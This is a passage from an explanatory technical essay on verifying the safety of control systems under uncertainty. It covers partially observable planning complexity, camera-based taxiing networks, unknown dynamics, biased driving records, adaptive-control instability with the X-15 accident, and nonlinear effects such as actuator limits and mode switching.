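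Linear systems with Gaussian noise avoid this problem because their beliefs are always bell curves, so an average and a table of variances and covariances describe them completely. For ten state variables, that is 65 numbers. Before switching the system on, the engineer can compute how 55 of them, the variances and covariances, will change over time.

Acting only on the average of a belief does little harm when costs are quadratic, but it can obscure a small chance of a collision. Consider a car at 15 metres per second whose road sensor has just read "dry", leaving a 1.1% probability of ice. If the friction coefficient is 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.1 on ice, its average is about 0.79. A controller that used this average would allow about 14 centimetres more for braking than on a road known to be dry, but if the road is icy, the car needs an extra 100 metres.

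### How hard it is to find the best plan

Computer scientists model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. The model has a finite number of states, actions and readings, with known probabilities for how each action changes the state and which reading follows. A policy is a rule for choosing each action based on the past actions and readings.

If the controller can see the state, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the model. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon, meaning a fixed number of steps, no larger than the size of the model's description. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and a complete problem is at least as hard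 as any other in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such a problem, and finding one would prove that P equals NP. This difficulty is in addition to the size of the model, which already has 1,024 states with ten hidden yes-or-no variables.

Settling for an approximately optimal policy, or for the best small one, makes the problem only a little easier. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for several versions of the problem, a fast algorithm that always comes within a constant factor of the best policy either does not exist or would contradict standard beliefs about complexity. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers only policies with a short description. Finding the best of these is a somewhat easier problem, in the class NP^PP, which lies within PSPACE. But calculating how well a given small policy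 will do over a finite number of steps is still complete for PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. So evaluating a controller can be computationally hard too, even for an analyst who doesn't want to improve it.

The problem can become undecidable when the system runs forever or has no fixed stopping time and the controller has only probabilistic information about the state. No algorithm then gives the right answer in every case, however much time and memory it has. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003). A typical undecidable question is whether any policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. They extend the result to several other ways of scoring a policy, including one based on avoiding bad states, which is close to what safety requires.

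These theorems are about the hardest cases, and a particular braking system may be easy to analyse. Their conditions matter because people sometimes cite them as if they ruled out all analysis. If later rewards count for less and less, a computer can ignore those in the distant future and approximate the best value to any precision, and only the exact comparison with a threshold is undecidable. The undecidability theorem is also about finding a policy. Once a designer has fixed a controller with a finite memory, a finite model becomes a chain of states with known transition probabilities, and standard methods can always finish calculating how likely the system is to fail, even if the chain is enormous.

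### When the sensor is a camera

Fixing the controller does not make a system easier to analyse if nobody can write an equation for its sensor. An equation such as y = x + noise gives the readings to expect from a position sensor in each state, but no such equation links a scene to its image. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) studies TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The network uses each image of 216,000 numbers to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. One position can produce very many images, depending on the light, the weather and the state of the camera.

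The errors also depend on the aircraft's position. TaxiNet was most accurate on the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from there. An error that pushes the aircraft off the line therefore makes further errors more likely, much as an error that grew with the state destabilised the one-line loop. Accuracy measured on a fixed set of images does not capture this, because the controller's mistakes affect which images the network receives next.

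To prove something about such a loop, analysts have to replace the missing equation with an assumption about the errors. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) present newer methods that use different assumptions from those of TaxiNet's analysts.

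| Method | Assumption about perception errors | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Each image brings a fresh error, with fixed probabilities for each true state | A probability of failure |
| Peper and colleagues | The same, but the probabilities may lie anywhere in intervals estimated from data | A minimum probability of success, with a stated confidence |
| Lin and colleagues | Errors never exceed a fixed size, and within it may follow the worst possible sequence | No failure within a set time |

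Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network in the model with a table of probabilities. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, and used 11,108 labelled images to count how often the network confused one band with another. The network identified the heading band correctly 67.5% of the time when the aircraft was heading straight, 51.6% when it was turned to the right, and 95.7% when it was turned to the left. A standard program then took under a tenth of a second to compute the probability of the aircraft leaving the taxiway within 30 steps. When the analysis also allowed for the limited number of images, it could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

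The paper also adds a check on the network's internal activity, which rejected about 17.9% of the images. After a set number of rejections in a row, the system hands over to a fallback such as the pilot. The model treats rejections as independent, which puts the probability of three in a row at 0.6%. As with the ten dry readings, a shared cause such as low sun could make rejections occur together and raise that probability to nearly 17.9%. The probabilities of misreading the aircraft's position and heading have the same weakness. The paper states that it assumes the images are representative and their distribution stays fixed, and it calls the result an average-case analysis.

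Peper and colleagues do not require exact probabilities. They divide the state space into tiles, collect estimates in each, and calculate a range for the probability of every possible error. A program then picks the values within those ranges that are worst for safety. This gives a lower bound on the system's probability of success, which holds with a given level of confidence in the data, say 95%.

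That minimum can be far below the actual success rate. In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of where the waypoint was. The method guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs, and the agent succeeded in every test run under the same conditions. The minimum also depends heavily on the size of the tiles. In one comparison, shrinking the tiles from 1 unit across to half a unit raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.9998 for the same system. For a car that climbs a hill using camera images, the method guaranteed success with a probability of 0.9991, but the car started only a few steps from the goal, already moving at or near top speed.

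The method's most useful addition is a test of whether the assumption still holds somewhere new. It compares fresh data with the original probability ranges and gives a confidence that the new probabilities lie inside them. In the waypoint task, this confidence was between 65% and 78% when conditions had not changed, and zero in ten altered environments where the agent succeeded in about half of its runs or fewer. Peper and colleagues left out milder changes because they could not say for certain whether those environments were within the model, so the test has not been tried on the cases where it would be most needed. Another limitation is that the overall score is the median across tiles, so up to half of the tiles can fit worse than the score suggests, and a loop that is going wrong is likely to be in an unusual tile.

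Lin and colleagues assume, without using probabilities, that the error can take any value up to a limit at every moment. They then compute all the states from which some sequence of such errors could cause a failure. This covers errors that persist or share a cause, as long as they stay within the limit. For an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway 20 metres wide, they based the limit on a network's errors on simulated images. They proved the original controller safe for 20 seconds with a limit that covered 99.68% of those errors. With a limit that covered 99.7%, it was no longer safe, although the same controller was safe with other settings.

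The remaining 0.32% is about 1 image in 300. If the camera supplied ten images a second and the errors in the estimates were independent, nearly half of all 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the limit. The proof would not cover those runs, although most would probably end well because a single bad estimate seldom steers an aircraft off a runway.

The other example is a rover that drives in the dark. Until it turns on its headlights, the error in its position estimate can grow by up to 10 centimetres per second in each direction. The method calculates how long the rover can safely leave them off. Simulating 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state missed many of the states that the method had identified as unsafe, because random errors rarely occur in the most damaging order. In a simplified version of the task, an established tool that also assumes worst-case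 errors marked out an unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large, so it would have rejected many safe starting states.

All three methods focus on the camera and assume the rest of the loop is known. In the runway example, the aircraft's speed is exactly 5 metres per second and its heading changes exactly as commanded, whatever the state of the tyres or the runway surface.

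## Why the dynamics cannot be fully known at design time

A proof about a closed loop covers only the dynamics that the analyst wrote down. Exact dynamics for a real system are either impossible to get or slow and expensive, as Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Formal Synthesis of Unknown Systems via Robust Simulation Relations* (2023). The case that designers cannot fully know them in advance rests on four claims:

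1. The numbers in the model differ from one unit to the next and change over time.
2. Every model leaves out some of the physics.
3. People react to the system, so part of the plant depends on the controller.
4. Nobody can list in advance every situation that the system will meet.

When engineers cannot fully know a system's dynamics at design time, they usually bound the uncertainty, let the system learn the dynamics in operation, or restrict where it may operate. How well each approach works, and what drawbacks it has, depends on why the dynamics are not fully known.

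### The same dose on different days

Two cars off the same production line have slightly different brakes because, as Pinto notes, manufacturing is precise only to within a tolerance. The brakes and tyres then wear. Such differences are usually modest, but in medicine they can be very large.

For an insulin pump that sets its own dose, the plant is a human body. Its dynamics depend strongly on insulin sensitivity, the drop in glucose that one unit of insulin produces. Insulin sensitivity varies several-fold between people, and within one person it rises with exercise, falls with illness and changes with the time of day.

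Suppose a wearer's glucose is 250 mg/dL, her target is 100, and one unit of insulin normally lowers it by 50. The right dose is 3 units. After a long run, one unit might lower it by 70, and the same 3 units would take her glucose to 40, below the 54 that clinicians regard as dangerously low. If she had flu and one unit lowered it by only 30, the same dose would leave her glucose at 160.

Feedback corrects part of this error, since the pump can give the dose in portions and stop if glucose falls too fast. But it cannot remove insulin it has already injected, which keeps working for hours. A cautious designer could assume the highest sensitivity and limit the dose to at most about 2.6 units. That keeps her glucose above 70 on the day of the run, but leaves it at 121 on an ordinary day and 173 with flu. This caution is sensible because low glucose can do damage within hours, while high glucose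 does most of its damage over years, but it means her glucose is usually higher than it needs to be.

The system could also learn her sensitivity, although yesterday's value may be wrong today. Many systems make the problem easier by asking the wearer to announce meals and exercise, but this gives the wearer back some of the work the machine was supposed to take over.

### What a bound costs

A one-line loop shows roughly how much worse control gets when the engineer can only bound a parameter. Let the dynamics be x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + bu(t) and the controller u = −kx, so each step multiplies the state by 1.1 − kb. The engineer knows only the lowest and highest values b can take. The best fixed k makes the multiplier equally far from zero at these two extremes. If the highest value is r times the lowest, the multiplier there has size 1.1(r − 1)/(r + 1).

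| Highest b divided by lowest b | Worst multiplier | Steps to cut an error to a tenth, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (b known exactly) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 22 |
| 21 | 1.00 | never |

An engineer who knows b only to within a factor of ten can still guarantee that the loop settles, but it may take 22 steps instead of the one step needed if b were known exactly. If b is known only to within a factor of 21, no fixed k guarantees that the loop settles.

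Data can narrow the range of possible parameter values. Schön and colleagues use data to compute a set of values that contains the true one with a chosen confidence. They then design a single controller that meets its requirement, with at least a stated probability, for every value in the set. More data shrinks the set, which allows a less conservative controller.

Varying parameters don't necessarily prevent analysis, because an analyst can often work with a range of values instead of the exact dynamics. But the engineer still has to supply the form of the equation, because the data are only used to estimate its parameters.

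### Physics that the model leaves out

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, illustrate the difference between epistemic and ontological uncertainty with a universe of two planets. If the model treats lumpy planets as points, its predictions are slightly off, and better measurements of the lumps would improve them. Gansch and Adee class this as epistemic uncertainty. If there is also a third planet that nobody has noticed, the predictions can fail completely, and measuring the first two more carefully will not help. They call this ontological uncertainty, where the model lacks something relevant and nobody knows it.

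The dynamics missing from a control model may be as simple as a delay. For the model x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.5u(t), the fastest controller is u = −2.2x, which brings the state to zero in one step. If the real actuator responds one step late, u(t−1) replaces u(t). A state that starts at 10 then goes to 11, 1.1, −10.9, −13.2, −2.5 and 11.7, in swings that grow by about 5% a step. With the gentler controller u = −0.6x, the state still settles to zero despite the delay.

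According to the model, any k between 0.2 and 4.2 gives a stable loop. If the real loop has one step of delay that the model omits, the upper limit is 2, and with two steps it is about 1.2. Engineers allow for this by keeping k well below the model's limit and accepting a slower response. This works if they have guessed roughly how much physics the model omits, since a k of 1.5 is stable with one step of delay but unstable with two.

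### People who react to the system

Leahy and colleagues list a system's own changes to its environment among the things that make it behave differently from what its designer expected. Pinto gives the example of echo chambers, which seem to arise when algorithms try to learn people's interests.

Changing a driverless car's controller can change how other drivers behave. Suppose drivers in the next lane move into any gap longer than 40 metres. A designer decides that 35 metres is too close for a driverless car to follow in the wet, and sets the distance to 45. Another car now moves into the middle of the gap, takes up 5 metres, and leaves only about 20 in front of the driverless car. Recordings made at 35 metres would not have shown this, because the drivers in them were reacting to the old controller.

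Designers can bound people's reactions to an autonomous car by assuming the worst case, but the car must then drive very slowly past every pedestrian. If they learn the reactions from measurements, they must measure again after each software change and as people get used to the cars. Restricting the domain works best because it can leave almost no one to react, as with an airport train on a fenced track, but a car restricted in this way couldn't drive people home.

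### Situations nobody has listed

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers of automated cars cannot foresee every situation, and that some risk always remains. They say this holds whether or not the car uses machine learning, because the difficulty comes from the open world it drives in.

The standard response is to define an operational design domain, which specifies the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather and hours. Gansch and Adee recommend starting with restrictions like these because whatever they exclude needs no further treatment. For example, a car that never drives in snow needs no model of snow. But specifying the conditions does not specify every event that can occur in them, such as a mattress falling off a lorry on a dry motorway at noon.

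The car also has to detect when it has left its domain. Leahy and colleagues want methods that can distinguish a system operating outside its envelope from one whose model describes the envelope wrongly. Even a correct alarm doesn't determine how to respond. In their example, a monitor detects that a car's brakes no longer slow it as they should, but cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier from now on, avoid some conditions, or stop altogether.

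Gansch and Adee say that redundant sensors and similar precautions do little against situations nobody thought of, because designers can build in only what they know. They prefer to monitor the system in the field and correct the model. Nolte and colleagues agree, and add that in severe cases the company must be prepared to ground the fleet. Under this policy, some road user encounters the unforeseen situation before the engineers learn of it.

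### Why operating data may not settle the matter

A closed loop can make it impossible to work out a system's dynamics from recorded data, a task known as identification. This limits learning in operation, which looks like the most general way to handle dynamics unknown at design time, since a system that runs for years collects far more data than any designer has.

Suppose an engineer wants to find a and b in a loop with dynamics x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), and has a perfect record of every state and action. The controller was u = −0.6x throughout. The table shows the factor that multiplies the state at each step for two possible plants.

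| Controller | Plant with a = 1.1, b = 0.5 | Plant with a = 2.6, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.6x, as in the record | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| u = −0.5x | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| u = −0.7x | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| u = −1.5x | 0.35 | −1.9 |

Both plants follow x(t+1) = 0.8x(t), so they produce the same record, however long it runs. Any other plant with a − 0.6b = 0.8 does too. Random disturbances do not help distinguish the plants, because the action is still −0.6 times whatever state results. An engineer who thought the first plant was the true one might well raise the gain to 1.5 to make the loop settle faster. If the second plant is the true one, the state then changes sign and nearly doubles in magnitude at every step.

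This example is extreme because the action is always an exact multiple of the current state. If the controller had responded to the previous reading, or had occasionally changed its gain, a long enough noisy record would have distinguished the plants. A milder form of the problem is common, though. A good controller keeps the state near its target, so its actions are small and similar and provide little information about the effect of a large one.

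The remedy is excitation, which means adding a signal r to the action that does not depend on the state. With u = −0.6x + r, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + br(t),

and a push of r = 1 moves the first plant by 0.5 and the second by 3. This is the probing side of the dual effect.

The experiment takes longer when the pushes are smaller. If random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 also act on the state, random pushes of the same size determine b to within about 0.25 in about 16 steps. Pushes a tenth as large take about 1,600 steps. At one reading every five minutes, the usual rate for a glucose sensor, 1,600 steps take five and a half days, but insulin sensitivity can change within hours.

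Larger pushes give a quicker answer but move the state more. With disturbances alone, the state varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1.7 in either plant. Pushes with a standard deviation of 1 raise this to 1.9 in the first plant and 5.3 in the second. If the unsafe states begin at a distance of 12, the first plant practically never reaches them, while the second spends about 2% of its time in them. The danger of the experiment therefore depends on b, which the experiment is meant to measure. An insulin pump that probed its wearer would have to give her slightly too much or too little insulin on purpose, without knowing how strongly she would react.

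### Records from drivers who could see the ice

Human drivers vary their actions a good deal, which may help with the problem of excitation, but records of their driving are still flawed because they leave out some of the things drivers act on.

Suppose 10% of roads are icy. Drivers take a corner fast 5% of the time when they see ice and 90% of the time on other roads. A fast corner ends in a skid with probability 0.5 on ice and 0.001 elsewhere. The recorder logs speed and skids but not ice.

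| Out of 10,000 corners | Icy | Not icy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Corners that drivers take fast | 50 | 8,100 | 8,150 |
| Skids on those fast corners | 25 | 8 | 33 |

In these records, 0.4% of fast corners end in a skid. A controller that cannot detect ice and takes every corner fast will skid on 500 of the icy corners and 9 of the others, or 5.1% of the total, which is more than twelve times the recorded rate. A larger data set would still give a rate of about 0.4%, because that is the correct rate for drivers who slow down for ice.

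Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, write the two rates as formulas. Let x be the visible state, u the action, x′ the next visible state and W the hidden variable. Let π(u | x, W) be the probability that the recorded driver chooses u. With E standing for the average over W given x, the frequencies in the records are

P_offline(x′ | x, u) = E[P(x′ | x, u, W) π(u | x, W)] / E[π(u | x, W)],

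while a controller that cannot see W will experience

P_online(x′ | x, u) = E[P(x′ | x, u, W)].

The formulas agree if π does not depend on W, meaning the driver ignores the ice or cannot see it either. Otherwise the records give most weight to the conditions in which people thought the action was safe. In the paper's example, the action is harmless under one of two equally likely values of W and causes a failure nine times in ten under the other. The recorded operator never takes the action in the dangerous case, so its safety record is perfect. A controller that takes the action without seeing W will stay safe only 55% of the time.

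Insulin records can mislead in the same way. Someone may take less insulin than usual before a run. If her log left out the runs, full doses would look nearly always safe, because she avoids them on the days when they would be unsafe.

Collecting new data with randomly chosen actions would remove the bias, but the car would sometimes take corners fast on ice, which is dangerous. Jing and Nakahira instead use the front-door adjustment, a correction from causal inference that works with the existing records. It needs a recorded quantity through which the action has its whole effect, and which the hidden variable does not influence directly. For a driver's push on the brake pedal, brake pressure might serve. The analyst estimates how the pedal affects the pressure, then how the pressure affects the car among drivers who pushed equally hard, and combines the two estimates. This requires the pressure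 to vary a little for the same push, for reasons unrelated to the road. Anti-lock brakes would make the method invalid here because they release pressure when a wheel begins to slide, so the road would influence the pressure directly.

Jing and Nakahira tested their controller on a simulated road with a changing speed limit and hidden slipperiness. The controller had to obey the limit for ten steps with a probability of at least 80%. It met this requirement, while an established method that relied on the recorded frequencies fell short even though its actions passed its own safety check. But Jing and Nakahira gave their controller an unbiased estimate of each action's long-term safety, so the test did not show how well one could extract that estimate from biased records.

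The theory also assumes that, given the visible state, the hidden variable's past values don't help predict its current value. The simulation draws slipperiness afresh at each step, with odds that depend on the car's position. Ice that lasts for several seconds would break the assumption unless the car's position were enough to tell whether the road was icy.

### Controllers that adjust themselves

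Adaptive control is the oldest form of learning during operation. An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs, in response to the errors it measures. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several such designs stable for plants with unknown parameters. They assumed that the designer knew the plant's structure, including a limit on its complexity. For controllers that work in steps, they also assumed that the plant's delay was a known whole number of steps.

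Those assumptions always fail to some extent, because every physical system has fast dynamics that its model omits and disturbances that nobody measures. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) found that omitted dynamics and unmeasured disturbances together could make the adaptive designs of the time unstable.

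The one-line loop can reproduce the mechanism. As before, a sensor that reads 1 too high leaves the state at rest at −1.5 and the reading at −0.5. The controller now raises k at every step, starting from 0.6, by a tenth of the squared reading. With an accurate sensor and a start near zero, this rule is harmless, because the readings shrink towards zero and k stops rising. With the faulty sensor, no value of k brings the reading to zero, so k keeps rising. The reading shrinks from −0.5 to about −0.1 as it does, so the loop appears to be improving. After nearly 500 steps k reaches 2, and if the plant has the one-step delay that the model left out, the loop is unstable from then on.

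Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant whose designer had modelled only its slow part. The omitted part was about fifteen times faster and well damped, so an engineer would normally consider it safe to ignore. When the command contained an oscillation of about 2.6 cycles per second, the controller's gains grew until the loop failed. An oscillation at half that frequency was harmless in the command, but when it entered as a disturbance on the measured output, the output seemed to settle while a gain drifted towards instability. Even a constant disturbance had this effect. A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure. The delay grew with the inverse square of the disturbance's size, so one a tenth as large took a hundred times as long.

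The proofs that an adaptive controller finds the true parameters require "sufficiently rich" inputs, which vary enough to reveal the dynamics. But Rohrs and colleagues showed that an input at the wrong frequency can destabilise the same controller.

They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. The journal version by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) has the same title and appeared with an editor's note on the long debate the work had caused. Researchers then modified the algorithms to counter these instabilities, and wide use in industry followed, according to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021). The 1983 conclusion therefore applies to the algorithms of that time, not to adaptive control in general.

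One remedy is to stop the gains at a preset boundary. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use such an algorithm to make control robust to unmodelled dynamics, for linear plants whose sensors can measure the full state. In the one-line loop, capping k at 1.5 would prevent the failure if the model omits a delay of one step, but not if it omits a delay of two. So the designer of a learning controller still needs a bound on what the model leaves out.

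A controller that changes after deployment is no longer the one the analyst examined. Leahy and colleagues suggest that such a system could rerun its own tests and update its verification, but they note that someone would then have to verify the part that does this.

### The X-15

An aircraft with an adaptive controller had crashed well before this debate. The X-15-3 was the third American X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft built and the only one with adaptive control. It broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams.

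One of the three X-15 aircraft had an adaptive controller that kept its gains as high as it could. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller monitored the frequencies at which instability was likely to appear. It lowered the gains if oscillations there passed a threshold and raised them otherwise. The designers therefore did not have to work out suitable gains for every speed and altitude. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains, particularly during re-entry, when its dynamics changed fastest.

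On the last flight, an electrical disturbance during the climb slightly degraded control. The aircraft drifted off its heading, reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet pointing 15 degrees to the right, and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive. The adaptive controller then began a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet.

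Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the aircraft and controller in simulation and modelled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. A loss that large makes the one-line loop unstable. The simulation reproduced the drift, the dive and the oscillation, but not the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault, and Dydek and colleagues state that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a design.

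That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 80% loss is an assumption about what the disturbance could have done. The modern controller's equations include a term for this sort of loss, which a designer can easily add after learning of it from an accident. The simulation shows that adaptation can handle a fault whose form the designer anticipated.

The controller was not the only thing that went wrong. Decades later, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues reviewed the accident for NASA to resolve open questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed. In a related paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014), Orr, Statler and Barshi point to failures in the electrical power, flight control and instruments, which also affected the pilot's decisions. They also point to oversights in the design of his displays and controls. The crash is therefore better evidence about how faults interact than about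 adaptive control alone.

### When neither the state nor the dynamics are known

Identification with added excitation worked in the one-line loop because the engineer could trust the record of the state. Suppose instead that the sensor multiplies the true state by an unknown factor c, so that the reading is y = cx. The readings then follow

y(t+1) = ay(t) + bcu(t),

and even the richest experiment gives only the product of b and c. An actuator strength of 0.5 with an accurate sensor, and a strength of 1 with a sensor that reads half the true value, produce identical data. If the unsafe states begin at 12, a reading of 8 is safe in the first case. In the second, the state is really 16.

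*Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (Banerjee and Goan, 2026) describes a wheeled robot that finds itself off course. It may have misjudged its position or have a loose wheel. To work out its position, it needs to know how its wheels behave, but to diagnose the wheel, it needs to know how far it has moved.

One experiment measured how much worse a simulated two-legged robot trained under normal conditions performed when researchers changed what it could sense, how its body responded, or both. In one severe setting, hiding some sensors reduced its performance by 19%, and altering the dynamics reduced it by 27%. Doing both reduced it by 77%, more than the 46% expected if the effects simply added up.

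That result is unusual. Banerjee and Goan tried 120 configurations, and in only about 13% of them did the combined loss exceed the sum by more than 5% of normal performance. An excess of that size was more common when the robot's actions took effect late (about 23% of configurations) than when they did not (about 9%), and in one configuration the excess reached 52%. An engineer who tested the two problems separately and added the losses would usually have estimated the combined loss about right or too high, but would occasionally have greatly underestimated it.

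The excess may also have a simpler cause than confusion between state and dynamics. A walking robot falls when its errors pass a certain size, so two disturbances that it survives separately can together make it fall, even if it has exact information about its state and dynamics. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it used only one kind of robot.

Banerjee and Goan propose a controller that keeps a joint belief about its state and its dynamics, and that slows down and probes when the two become entangled. A full joint belief is too large to compute, so they use a score for the entanglement instead. Part of the score comes directly from the number of hidden sensors and the length of the delay, which the experimenters knew because they had set them. A robot with an undiagnosed fault would not have those numbers. The other part comes from prediction models that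 are frozen after training. These models cannot learn from a probe, so the proposed cycle of probing and learning is still untested.

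## What non-linear dynamics take away from the analyst

An analyst who could measure every state variable and knew the dynamics exactly would still have trouble if the dynamics were not linear. In a linear system, adding two starting states and their input sequences produces the sum of the two original trajectories, and doubling a starting state and its inputs doubles the trajectory. This property, called superposition, defines linearity. Braking distance lacks it, since doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

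In a linear loop, superposition lets an engineer predict every response from a few tests. A loop with two state variables needs three runs: one from (1, 0), one from (0, 1), and one from (0, 0) with a single push of size 1. The trajectory from (3, −2) is then three times the first run minus twice the second, and the response to a later or larger push is a shifted or scaled copy of the third. Starting a thousand times further from the target makes the trajectory a thousand times larger but doesn't change its shape, so if small errors die out, large ones do too.

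### An actuator with a limit

Every real actuator has a limit, and that alone breaks superposition. Let the plant be

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t),

with the controller u = −0.7x, but suppose the actuator cannot push harder than 1 in either direction. Linear analysis ignores the limit, finds a multiplier of 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, and predicts that the error halves at every step.

| Step | Linear prediction, start 4.9 | Actual state, start 4.9 | Actual state, start 5.1 |
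|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 4.38 | 5.62 |
| 20 | 0.000005 | 1.17 | 8.83 |
| 30 | 0.000000005 | 0.001 | 28.7 |

The limit takes effect when 0.7x exceeds 1, which happens beyond about 1.43. From there on, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 1. The state stays where it is if 1.2x − 1 = x, so at x = 5. Subtracting 5 from both sides of the equation gives

x(t+1) − 5 = 1.2(x(t) − 5),

so the distance from 5 grows by 20% a step on either side. A state that starts just below 5 drifts down until it is within 1.43 of zero, where the halving takes over. One that starts just above 5 moves away for ever. The same happens in mirror image at −5.

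A resting point's region of attraction is the set of starting values from which the loop settles at that point. For zero, the region here runs from −5 to 5, excluding the end points. The loop has three resting points. A linear loop could not have exactly three, because if it rested at 5, superposition would make it rest at every multiple of 5 as well.

A better controller would not widen the region, because at 5 the plant adds 1 to the state at every step and the actuator can remove at most 1. Stein (2003), in a lecture on unstable plants first given in 1989, lists as a basic fact that closed loops with unstable components are only locally stable. The actuator limit does much less harm when the plant is stable on its own. With a plant multiplier of 0.9 instead of 1.2, the state would return to zero from any start.

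One of Stein's examples is the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter that is aerodynamically unstable, so it cannot fly without its control system. A prototype crashed on landing during one of its first test flights, in February 1989, and Stein attributes the crash partly to the control system.

Aircraft actuators can also move only so fast. If a command calls for a large, quick movement, the control surface falls behind, which acts like a delay. Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997), in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen*, explain that a fighter of this kind typically tolerates an extra lag of 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle. Reaching the rate limit uses up much of that margin and makes it more likely that pilot and aircraft will start to oscillate against each other. Gentle flying would not reveal the problem, because its commands stay below the limit.

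Linear analysis still works near a resting point. If the linear approximation there settles, the real loop also settles from any start near enough to that point. A good controller keeps the state near its target, which is why linear models are so useful to engineers. But the theorem doesn't specify how near the start must be. The distance of 5 came from a separate calculation, which was easy only because the loop has one variable and one kind of limit.

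### Other places to end up

A loop with several resting points may settle at the wrong one. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, analysed a loop built around TaxiNet, the network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They replaced the camera and the aircraft's motion with trained networks, so the entire loop became a single network. They found two stable resting points and an unstable one within 5 metres of the centre line and 15 degrees of its direction. At a resting point, the aircraft keeps rolling at a constant distance from the line. At least one of the stable points must be off the line, so from some starting states this loop would hold the aircraft to one side of it.

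Vincent and Schwager also computed a region of attraction for each stable point by working backwards from it for 51 steps, or about ten seconds. A system that starts inside one of these regions is guaranteed to settle at that region's stable point. The computation doesn't show where the system ends up if it starts outside both regions, and the results are exact only for the networks that stand in for the camera and the aircraft.

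A loop may also settle into an oscillation that sustains itself. The loop x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.5u(t−1), whose actuator acts one step late, swings more and more widely under u = −2.2x. If the actuator can push by at most 20, the swings level off at 10 or 11 in each direction and continue indefinitely, with each cycle taking about six steps, whether the state started at 0.1 or at 10. The limit helps here because it stops the growth caused by too high a gain. Without the limit, the loop is linear and swings at a constant size only if the gain is exactly 2, and that size depends on the starting state.

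### A little more wind

A slightly stronger constant push moves the resting point of a linear loop slightly, but it can abruptly change how a non-linear loop behaves. Such a change is called a bifurcation. It can happen in the earlier plant, with multiplier 1.2 and an actuator limit of 1, when a steady push w, such as a crosswind, acts on it. With w = 0.70, a state that starts at zero settles at 1.4. With w = 0.72, it never settles. After 23 steps it is still below 2 and seems nearly at rest, but by step 39 it has passed 10.

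With a wind of w, the stable resting point is at 2w and the nearest unstable one is at 5(1 − w). As the wind gets stronger, they approach each other, and at w = 0.714 they meet and disappear. The actuator can push by up to 1, which is enough to resist a wind of 0.72, but the controller does not use its full strength until the state has reached 1.43. By then the plant's own growth adds nearly 0.29 a step, and growth and wind together slightly exceed the actuator's limit. A gain of 1.2 would have held the state at 0.72.

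An engineer who tested this loop at 0.70 and extrapolated would have predicted a resting point of 1.44.

### Switching between modes

Many loops switch between modes, as when a car goes from cruise control to emergency braking. An analyst can't establish that such a loop is stable by checking each mode separately, because switching between two stable modes can make the loop unstable. Let mode A turn the state (x, y) into (2y, 0), and let mode B turn it into (0, 2x). In either mode alone, every starting state reaches (0, 0) within two steps. Suppose the loop uses A when y is larger than x in absolute value, and B otherwise. From (0, 1) it goes to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling at every step. Well-timed switching between two unstable modes can also produce a loop that settles.

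In this example the rule changes sharply at the boundary between the modes, but a system can be unstable even without such a jump. In *Instability in the simplest class of continuous switched linear systems*, Ponce, Carmona and colleagues find that this can happen in systems with three state variables and two stable linear modes that match along the plane where they meet. No algorithm can decide stability for every switching system.

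### Errors that grow exponentially

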